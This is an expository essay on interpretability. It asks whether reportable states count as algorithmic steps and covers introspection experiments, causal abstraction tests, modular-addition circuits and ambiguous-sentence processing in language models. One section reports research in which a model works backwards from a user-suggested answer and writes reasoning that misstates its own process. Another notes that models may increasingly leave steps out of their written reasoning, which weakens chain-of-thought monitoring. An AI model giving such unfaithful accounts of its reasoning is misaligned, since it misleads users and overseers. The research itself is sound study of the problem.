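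This proposal fits the idea that the settled states in PROPEL, VOMIT, PROPEL are reportable and the activations between them are not. But whether a state is reportable then depends partly on the length of the averaging period. In the two-unit network for "star", the heavenly-body sense leads after each of the first two updates. Averaged over those two updates, it leads by 0.48 to 0.32. Averaged over the first six, the film-star sense leads by 0.53 to 0.27, and the listener would presumably notice only that sense. The network behaves the same way whichever period we use, so whether the early lead is a step can't depend on that choice.

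### How a language model explains its arithmetic

Language models can fluently explain how they reached an answer, and researchers can compare those explanations with the models' internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

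Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. Its explanation, like those of Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, describes a plausible way to get the answer, but apparently not the one the model used.

If we relied on the model's explanation, "carry 1" would be an algorithmic state and the estimate of 92 would belong to the implementation. The evidence from inside the network suggests the opposite. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so there could be a carry in the rest, but the two paths would still contribute to the answer without appearing in the explanation.

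This explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have helped produce the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help, because the model uses its own earlier words as input. If it writes "carry the 1" and then relies on those words, the carry is a step in its algorithm, whatever process produced the words.

Even then, the written order can be misleading. When Anthropic's researchers gave a model a calculation involving the square root of 0.64, they found that it worked out the square root of 64, as its written reasoning indicated. In another problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5. It couldn't calculate the cosine, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, then wrote its reasoning as if it had found the cosine first and used it to reach 4. The number 0.8 is a real intermediate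 state, but the written reasoning is wrong about where it came from.

Models also take steps that they don't write down. When Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activates features for Texas. If researchers replace these with features for California, the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing down their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. So as pretraining improves, a model may be able to leave more steps out of its written reasoning.

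### Testing whether models can introspect

If someone asked Claude whether it had thought of Texas, it would probably say yes. The answer would be true, but the model could have given it by working through the question about Dallas again. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions that a report has to meet to count as introspection:

- **Accuracy:** the report describes the internal state correctly.
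- **Grounding:** the report depends on that state, and would have changed if the state had been different.
- **Internality:** the model doesn't infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state before it puts the state into words. Blurting out "love" because something has activated the concept of love isn't enough.

To test for this, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a particular word, and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern representing the concept. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The production models Lindsey tested reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials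 without an injection.

The injections didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they didn't simply bias it toward saying yes. But most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections could take over the response or make it unintelligible. Lindsey also warns that the models may invent much of what they say about how an injection feels.

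In a different experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have used its earlier internal state, and not just the text, to determine whether it had meant to say "bread".

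Later work has reproduced the basic result in open models but made it harder to interpret. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model. Both models often detected an injection and never reported one in the control trials, but they frequently misidentified the concept, often as "apple". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a related criticism, that models may be detecting a general anomaly, since they can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input.

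Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on that change. That may be right, but it doesn't help us much in identifying steps. If a model reports only that something unusual is happening, we can't tell whether it has just thought of Texas or California.

There is also evidence that models register more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in a network's middle layers, but these signs weakened before the output. A success rate of 20% may therefore underestimate what the model registers internally.

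Zou and colleagues looked for the mechanism that turns such a state into a report. They gave three open models a text with ten labelled positions, injected a concept at one position and asked the models to identify that position. With concepts that had done well in earlier trials, the models were correct on average in 44%, 54% and 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. When nothing was injected, they correctly answered "none" in only 63% to 89% of trials.

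The researchers found that a group of 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, influenced whether a model reported a change at all. One or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. When the researchers reset the 32 heads to the values they had without an injection, the model reported a position less often, even if the later heads still supplied that position.

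Whether a model reports a state depends on other parts of the network as well as on the state itself, which is a problem for the view that algorithmic steps must be reportable. An internal "Texas" could play the same role in producing "Austin" whether or not the model had the machinery to report it. Training can also improve that machinery. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) cites work in which light additional training raised detection of injected patterns to up to 95.5%, and correct naming of new concepts to 71.2%. Such training might alter other processes too, but if it only improved reporting, it would be odd to say that it had added steps to how the model answers questions about Dallas.

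These experiments mostly concern patterns that researchers put into the network, not the steps a model takes to solve a problem. Evidence about more ordinary self-knowledge is mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models', so the models seemed to have no special access to their own processing of language.

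### What a report is worth

We could weaken the criterion to require only that someone, not necessarily the reasoner, can say what a state represents. This would fit the view of the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should try to identify an AI system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes to propositions. One of his goals is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of these attitudes. An outside observer could read such a record even if the system could not describe itself.

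This version is better because it allows for an unreported "Texas" or a digit carried in a cash register. But the condition still isn't sufficient. We could describe the word recorder's state after "a man threw up" as representing vomiting, and log that description, though the recorder never compares two senses. The condition may not be necessary either, since a network might use features that affect its answers in a regular way but don't correspond to any proposition we can express.

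Reportability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to be algorithmic, but reports can be good evidence. The best reports are immediate, specific and unprompted, and fit the person's timing and mistakes. If a listener interrupts "A man threw up a ball" to say "Oh, I thought he was ill", this supports an account in which VOMIT led before PROPEL recovered. If the listener says nothing, VOMIT may still have led, but too briefly to enter short-term memory, or the listener may not have thought it worth mentioning. If someone describes weighing both meanings only after an experimenter has explained the ambiguity, they may be theorizing about how people read the sentence rather than remembering that they weighed both meanings.

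## Testing a proposed algorithm by intervening on the network

When Cottrell built the network for "deck", he decided which unit stood for the ship and chose its connections accordingly. Nobody does this for a trained network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe trained networks as grown rather than built. They point out that researchers know every weight, can record any activation exactly and can repeat an experiment perfectly, yet typically don't know how the network does its task.

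A designer's labels could mislead, but they at least suggested an algorithm and where to look for it. A trained network has no such labels, so researchers have to propose an algorithm and where it is implemented, then test the proposal.

### Information that a network has but doesn't use

Researchers can look for a state by training a small separate model, called a probe, to predict some value from the network's activations on many inputs. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about that value, but the network may not use that information.

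A hypothetical network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. One hidden unit holds $a+b$, another holds $c$, and the output unit adds the two. A third hidden unit holds $b+c$, but its connection to the output unit has a weight of 0. A probe could read $b+c$ perfectly from this third unit, even though changing the unit's activation would never change the output.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to one in neuroscience. Recording from neurons can show that their activity correlates with a movement or an emotion, but researchers have to stimulate or silence the neurons to find out whether they help cause it. The equivalent in an artificial network is to replace some activations and observe the effect on the output.

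In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give three conditions for saying that part of a network represents something. The part has to carry information about it, the network has to use that information for its task, and the part has to be able to misrepresent it. The $a+b$ unit meets all three. If the first two numbers are 1 and 2 and we set the unit to 9, the network treats their sum as 9 and gives the wrong answer we would expect. The $b+c$ unit meets only the first condition.

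### Swapping in a value from another input

Suppose we don't know how the network adds and are considering two algorithms. Algorithm A adds $a$ and $b$ first, then $c$, while Algorithm B adds $b$ and $c$ first, then $a$. Both give the same answer for every input, so we can't tell which one the network uses just by running it on inputs and checking its outputs.

We can separate them with an interchange intervention, which runs the system on one input, the base, but gives an intermediate variable the value it would have for another input, the source. Here the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7):

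| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate variable | $a+b$ | $b+c$ |
| Base alone | 3, then 3 + 3 = 6 | 5, then 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Source alone | 9, then 9 + 7 = 16 | 12, then 4 + 12 = 16 |
| Base with the source's intermediate value | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

Now we do the same to the network. Putting the source's activation into the $a+b$ unit gives 12, as algorithm A predicts. Algorithm B would fit only if swapping some unit or group of units gave 13. Swapping the $c$ unit gives 10, swapping both the $c$ and $a+b$ units gives 16, and swapping the $b+c$ unit leaves the answer at 6. No combination gives 13, so algorithm B does not fit.

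The experiment can show which algorithm the network follows only if the two algorithms predict different outputs for the chosen inputs. If the source had been (4, 5, 6), both would have predicted 12.

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind this test. It treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, in which each variable has a rule for calculating it from others. To intervene on a variable is to override its rule, for instance by fixing its value. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use, the algorithm $H$ matches the network $L$ if

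$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in a chosen set. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates interventions in the same way. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and describe the result in the algorithm's terms. On the right, we make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and run that.

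This resembles the earlier condition for a self-contained description, but it also covers states we produce by intervening. Foster's abstraction relation leaves out detail too, but it compares only the sequences that the two systems go through without intervention.

### Weak and strong equivalence again

A causal model doesn't need any intermediate variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats a table of inputs and outputs as a model with two variables, and such a table is a causal abstraction of the network it describes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any network has a trivial model with effectively one variable. Without intermediate variables, causal abstraction amounts to weak equivalence.

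Each intermediate variable we add makes the test more demanding, because the network must also respond correctly when we change that variable. Algorithms A and B are weakly equivalent, but a network that matches only A under interventions is strongly equivalent to A at that level of description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match what happens inside the network.

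The test ignores time, which Pylyshyn wanted strong equivalence to cover. A network that always takes the same number of steps could pass as an implementation of an algorithm that loops more often for harder inputs, if the variables we compare respond in the same way.

### Values spread over many units

The adding network is easy to test because each value has its own unit. Geiger and colleagues discuss a harder case, a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results.

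The first example is a network with hand-picked weights. If numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for the first two objects, one hidden unit calculates $x_1 - x_2$ and another calculates $x_2 - x_1$, and any negative result becomes 0. For objects 3 and 5, the units hold 0 and 2, and for two identical objects they both hold 0. The algorithm's variable "the first pair match" therefore corresponds to whether the two units hold equal values.

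In networks trained on the task, however, Geiger and other colleagues found no groups of units that could play the part of each variable. The algorithm did fit after they rotated the space of a layer's activations. If a layer has two units, each of its states is a point on a plane, and rotating the axes replaces the two activations with two new numbers. After a 45-degree rotation, for example, one number is proportional to the sum of the activations and the other to their difference. Swapping one of the new numbers usually changes both units' activations.

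Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation in two stages. We first translate the network's variables into new ones without losing information, then group the new variables into the algorithm's variables. So whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations we permit.

Researchers often find the rotation with distributed alignment search. They choose an algorithm and decide how many of the new numbers to assign to each of its variables. A learning procedure then adjusts the rotation to make swaps in the network produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps for which the prediction is right. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), work by Wu and others in 2023 made such tests practical for large language models.

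An algorithm that scores 90% might fail on a scattering of unrelated inputs, or it might hold for most kinds of input and always fail for one kind. For example, the word-by-word description of the "threw up" network might fail after stories about illness. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes grouping inputs by whether swapping their internal values has the effect the algorithm predicts. A classifier then learns to recognise the groups, so researchers can predict where the algorithm will hold. The failures can also suggest a better algorithm.

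An algorithm that fits a network perfectly isn't always the best explanation of it. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one, which it wrongly treats as matching. Strictly, it implements a comparison algorithm with that exception built in. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may be the better explanation because it lets us say that the network misrepresents that pair. If we wrote every error into the algorithm, no state would ever count as a misrepresentation.

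### Mappings that do the work themselves

The freedom to translate can also make the test too easy. In the adding network with the idle $b+c$ unit, algorithm B failed when we swapped whole units. Suppose we now describe the hidden layer with three new numbers:

- the activation of the $b+c$ unit;
- the activation of the $c$ unit;
- the activations of the $a+b$ and $c$ units added together, minus that of the $b+c$ unit, which always comes to $a$.

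We can recover the original activations from these three numbers. For the base they are 5, 3 and 1. If we change the 5 to the source's 12 and keep the others, the $a+b$ and $c$ units have to add up to 13 for the last number to stay at 1. The $a+b$ unit therefore goes from 3 to 10, and the output is 13, as algorithm B predicts. The $b+c$ unit still has no effect on the output, so the swap works only because the translation also changes the $a+b$ unit, which does. A rotation can't produce this result in this network, so the verdict on algorithm B depends on whether we allow only rotations or any reversible linear translation.

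Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the translation, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that performs it. Their theorem covers interchange interventions and assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
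- in every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output;
- the algorithm's variables can be assigned to the network's layers in a suitable order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

This might be so because, if the activations still identify the whole input, a complicated enough mapping can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, then select activations that make the rest of the network produce that output. We had the same problem with the word recorder, where we did the parsing ourselves when we chose the labels.

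Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a learning procedure can find such mappings. They trained small networks with three hidden layers on the task with two pairs of objects, and compared three kinds of mapping: the units as they are, rotations, and a flexible non-linear mapping that was itself a neural network. With rotations, the natural algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the last one, which seemed to indicate where the network made its comparisons. With the flexible mapping, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer suggested a location. The flexible mapping also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

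Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in Pythia, a family of language models. The models read a text about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, that ends with "Kristi gave it to", and have to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger of the four models tested learned the task. Yet a flexible mapping made the algorithm fit models of all four sizes, and the fit was perfect even for models with random weights. Since the models with random weights didn't choose the right name, they couldn't have been using the algorithm to do so.

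However, a mapping that exists in theory may be very hard to learn. One of the algorithms for the object task copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. The theorem implies that this algorithm should fit too, but its score stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping. The flexible mapping scored over 99% on its training examples when it had only 1,000. With 1.28 million training examples, it didn't get above 55% on them, presumably because it was too small to learn such a complicated function.

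### Several explanations that pass

Even with a strict choice of mapping, more than one algorithm may pass the test. In another invented network, three hidden units copy $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the output unit adds all three at once. If we rotate the first two axes, we can swap the sum of $a$ and $b$ while keeping their difference. With the same base and source as before, the first two units become 4 and 5, and the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If we instead rotate the last two axes and swap the sum of $b$ and $c$, those units become 5.5 and 6.5, and the output is 1 + 5.5 + 6.5 = 13. The algorithm that adds $a$ and $b$ first and the one that adds $b$ and $c$ first both pass, although the network never adds two of the numbers in a separate step.

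In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler functions. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true, check whether only the second is true, and return true if either check succeeds.

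They used two strategies. In the first, they chose two algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the variables of each. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. In the second, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. They found 85 circuits, whose units could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in an average of about 536 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

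As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 with the first strategy and from 38 to 910,000 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

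These totals overstate the problem of identifying which states are steps, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The location matters to someone who wants to alter a particular unit, but both explanations give the same list of steps. More seriously, different algorithms can also pass.

XOR is also an unusually weak test. Apart from the random noise added to the inputs, it has four cases, so there are only 16 ways to pair a base with a source. Tasks with more varied inputs allow many more swaps for which two algorithms could give different outputs.

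The problem also arises beyond XOR. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers, which had three units each, they found 3,209 circuits that gave the right answers. They didn't test competing algorithms in this network, so we know only that the circuit isn't unique. Nobody knows whether a large language model would have more or fewer possible explanations, because nobody can list all the candidates.

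### Narrowing the choice

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones such as rotations. Besides saving the test, this restriction reflects how networks compute. Units work with weighted sums of activations, so later layers can easily use information that such a sum can extract. If a mapping needs several layers to find a value, the network would probably need several layers to use it.

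Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use one algorithm and others to use a second algorithm that always gives the same answer, so they knew which algorithm each network used. The task involved three pairs of objects, and the network had to decide whether the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. The first algorithm follows that description. The second checks whether the first and second pairs both match, checks whether the second and third both match, and accepts if either check succeeds. In the layer trained to hold the algorithm's variables, the correct algorithm scored perfectly with simple mappings, while the other scored about 65% or 75%. With flexible mappings, the two scored almost the same.

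This result favours simple mappings, but the training method had assigned each variable to its own group of units, which made the variables easy for a simple mapping to find. Networks trained without such assignments might store variables differently. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, in which a pattern's direction records the symbol and its size records the symbol's position. A rotation can't separate the two. In 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that used a non-linearly stored variable in its processing, but researchers who look mainly for linear representations are unlikely to find other kinds.

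A second reply is to require the mapping to work on new kinds of input. In the main experiment with Juana and Kristi, the test sentences were new but could contain names used to train the mapping. When Sutter and colleagues tested only on names not used in training, the flexible mapping failed on the model with random weights. On the trained model it still scored perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. The mapping apparently relied on particular names in the random model, but on something that applied to names in general in the trained model.

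This seems the most useful of the replies, because it holds the mapping to the same standard as any other explanation. It also suggests running the same search on an untrained copy of the network as a routine check. If the algorithm fits the copy just as well, the score reflects the mapping rather than what the network learned. But generalisation can't separate algorithms A and B in the network that adds all three numbers at once, because both mappings work for any numbers we choose.

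Preferring simpler explanations may help in such cases, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms tend to predict better. But a simple algorithm can need a complicated mapping to the network, and it isn't clear how to weigh the simplicity of one against that of the other. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, which arose because a powerful probe can learn to calculate a value that the network never calculates. Méloux and colleagues add that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more unit.

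They also consider accepting more than one algorithm. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, due to Lagrange and Hamilton, that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If we want to predict or control a network, two algorithms that work equally well may both be acceptable. This is less satisfying if we want to know whether a certain state is a step. In the network that adds three numbers at once, the best answer may be that $a+b$ is a step relative to algorithm A, $b+c$ is a step relative to algorithm B, and nothing in the network favors either algorithm.

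### An explanation that is always available

We can always explain a network's answer by writing down every calculation it performs on the input, from the first layer to the last. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. They note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input, but that it is rarely a good explanation because it is neither short nor illuminating. For the largest Pythia model in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, it would include hundreds of millions of multiplications for each word.

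The network's own full set of rules also passes every interchange test, since any system is an abstraction of itself. So does a table of its inputs and outputs, which has no intermediate variables to swap. A perfect score therefore doesn't show how much of what happens between input and output the proposed algorithm captures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation is a kind of compression that helps people understand, and that how much detail it should keep depends on what they want to do with it. Someone checking a safety-critical system may need more detail than someone who wants to steer a chatbot roughly.

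If every calculation can count as part of an explanation, networks may not have separate algorithmic and implementational levels. Ku and colleagues argue that neural networks blur the line between the two, and that explanations of how they work may have parts that span both levels. Researchers also draw the line in different places. Ku and colleagues discuss circuits and replacing activations under implementation, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve that level for the multiplications and the hardware, and treat the steps found inside a network as algorithmic.

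Some of this blurring disappears once we name an algorithm, as it did for the "threw up" network. The rest comes from imperfect matches between the algorithm and the network. If an algorithm correctly predicts the results of 90% of swaps, we need the activations to explain the other 10%, and we may find that the size of an activation, which we had dismissed as a detail, determines when the algorithm fails.

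## What such tests have found in trained networks

### Adding on a clock face

In some small networks that learn to add around a clock face, the size of an activation does determine when the algorithm fails. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because the count restarts after 12. This is addition modulo 12, and it works the same way with any other number of hours. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a clock with 59 hours and described two procedures, which they call the clock and the pizza.

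Both procedures start by placing the numbers around a circle. The networks learn this circle in training, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. On a circle for 12 numbers, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°. The clock procedure adds the angles to get 120°, the position of 4. The pizza procedure takes the point halfway between 1 and 3, which lies at 60°, in the direction of 2, and doubles that angle to get 4. Either way, the network then scores every possible answer by how close it is to the result.

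The halfway point also has a distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers get further apart. On a circle with a radius of 1:

| Sum | Answer | Direction of halfway point | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 6 + 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 5 + 11 | 4 | none | 0 |
| 4 + 10 | 2 | none | 0 |

For 6 + 10, the halfway point is 8, and doubling it gives 16, which is 4 on the clock. But 5 and 11 are opposite each other, as are 4 and 10, so the halfway point of both pairs is the centre. The pizza procedure therefore can't distinguish 5 + 11 from 4 + 10, although the clock procedure can.

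The scores for a possible answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ show the same difference:

$$\text{clock} = \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p} \qquad \text{pizza} = \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the number of hours, and $k$ is the number of places from 0 to 1 around the circle, so $k = 1$ on an ordinary clock. The extra factor in the pizza score is the halfway point's distance from the centre.

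A clock with 59 hours has no exactly opposite pairs, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles that order the numbers differently. In one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, 0 and 1 are 17 places apart on the first circle, so two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite, and their halfway point is only 0.03 from the centre. On the second circle, where 0 and 1 are 3 places apart, the same pair's halfway point is 0.53 from the centre. The network adds the scores from all its circles, so the second can make up for the first.

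Zhong and colleagues compared a network with constant attention, which averages the two numbers, to one that could learn how to combine them. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for 75%.

Isolating a circle is also an intervention, because it removes everything else the network has learned about the input numbers. With one circle isolated, the first network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, as the pizza procedure predicts. The second network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The first network answered 32.8% of sums correctly with only its main circle and 91.4% with three circles.

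The circles therefore passed a causal test. The evidence for the doubling step is weaker. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, Zhong and colleagues confirmed it by listing the relevant layer's output for every possible input. This shows that the output fits the step, but not how the layer produces it.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us solve a problem modulo a large number by solving easier problems modulo smaller numbers.

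Suppose we want to add 10 and 7 on a clock with 12 hours. Both numbers leave a remainder of 1 when we divide them by 3, so the answer must leave 2. That makes it 2, 5, 8 or 11. When we divide by 4, the remainders are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the answer must leave 1. That makes it 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 5, the only number on both lists.

This method doesn't work for 59, which is prime, so McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version. For example, suppose the answer is 5 on a clock with 11 hours. On a circle in the usual order, its neighbours are 4 and 6. On a circle in the order 0, 4, 8, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 10, 3, 7, its neighbours are 1 and 9. If one group of units responds to 4, 5 and 6 and another responds to 1, 5 and 9, only 5 gets support from both. In a real network, support decreases gradually with distance around each circle, and the network outputs the answer with the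 most support.

A network needs few circles to pick out the right answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the circles are random and their scores add up, five circles are enough for a clock with 59 hours. They give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. With 5,900 hours, nine circles give the same guarantee. The number of circles in their trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours.

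To test the account, they fitted a simple wave formula to each unit and replaced the unit's real input with the value from the formula. Accuracy did not fall across a wide range of networks, though in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the later layers needed extra terms. This shows that the waves are sufficient and that the remaining detail in the units is implementational for this task. But the test doesn't favour the abstract algorithm over the clock or the pizza, since the formula is compatible with both. It also doesn't show that "the answer is 1, 5 or 9" is a separate intermediate value. Showing that would require swapping that value in from another sum.

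Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock hardly occurs in practice. They recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most in 703 trained networks, and found almost indistinguishable patterns for constant and learned attention. They also plotted the activity in the first layer after attention for two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one with each kind of attention. In both plots the points filled a disc, as halfway points do, whereas the clock procedure would keep every point on the rim.

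This is evidence about the shape of the representations. It doesn't explain why the two networks failed differently when Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle. Networks can share a representation in one layer and still use it differently afterwards.

Whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of description. They are the same at the level McCracken and colleagues chose, because they give the same answers and both combine several circles that each narrow the answer down. At the level of a single circle they differ, because only the pizza keeps the distance from the centre. Doubling the direction of the pizza's halfway point and dropping the distance gives the clock's state, except when the point is exactly at the centre and has no direction, so the clock is almost an abstraction of the pizza in Foster's sense. But the distance determines how much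 each circle contributes and which sums fail, so the clock isn't a self-contained description of a pizza network.

The pizza account also lets us predict that if we remove every circle except the first, the network will have trouble with numbers that differ by 26 or 33. The activations for all 3,481 possible sums contain this information, but it would be hard to find by looking through them.

Larger networks are harder to describe in this way. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) swapped activations between inputs in a 48-layer transformer and found that some layers added little to the final answer. This helps locate the computation but doesn't show which procedure a layer carries out.

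### Two senses of one word

Language models keep a long list of activations for each word or part of a word, and each layer revises the list using the lists for earlier words. Researchers can compare a model's activations for the same word in different sentences to find out how it distinguishes two senses of the word.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, did this in three models with sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". In the largest model, the typical distance between the two sets of activations (0 for identical directions) rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42. But the next words the model would predict from the two sets continued to diverge up to the last layers, even though distance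 alone might suggest that it separates the senses and then partly merges them again.

They then swapped activations between paired sentences and counted how many of the ten most likely next words came to match those of the other sentence. In the largest model, about 23% matched after a swap in the early layers, 66% to 69% in the middle layers and 95% in the late ones. Because the swap was at the position where the model produces its prediction, a late swap was bound to carry most of the prediction with it. The figures for the middle layers are more informative, because many layers still had to process the swapped activations.

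Such a swap also replaces everything the model has stored at that position, including information about the context unrelated to the word's sense. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a more selective test in GPT-2. Turning off the neurons that responded differently to a word's two senses reduced the model's accuracy in distinguishing them by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for neurons that responded alike to both. The neurons that responded differently are the model's closest equivalent to the old sense units, though the modest drop suggests that the distinction doesn't depend on them alone.

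These results do not show that a model first favours one sense of a word and then switches to another, as from heavenly body to celebrity in "The astronomer married the star". The sentences in these experiments usually make the sense clear, so the model may never favour the wrong one. Sentences that mislead their readers are a better test.

### Sentences that mislead

"After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the states that make a model prefer one continuation. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds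 to by reading the texts that activate it most.

In Pythia-70m, a small model, some features responded to the objects of verbs, some to subjects and some to the ends of clauses. On ambiguous sentences, features for both readings were active at once, much as PROPEL and VOMIT can both be partly active. Hanna and Mueller turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and moved the end of the clause back to "signed". This changed the model's preferred continuation from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

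The subject, object and clause features therefore passed a causal test as a group, but they are only part of the mechanism. Hanna and Mueller scored how well all the features they had selected reproduced the model's preference, with 1 being a perfect match. The score was 3.48 for sentences like the one about the politician and 0.20 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" may be the start of a new clause. Many of the influential features only detected particular words, such as "the".

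The experiment doesn't show that the readings suppress each other, as competing sense units do. Hanna and Mueller raised one group of features and switched off the other at the same time, so we can't tell whether raising one group alone would have lowered the other. They say it's unclear whether models recognise the readings as mutually exclusive.

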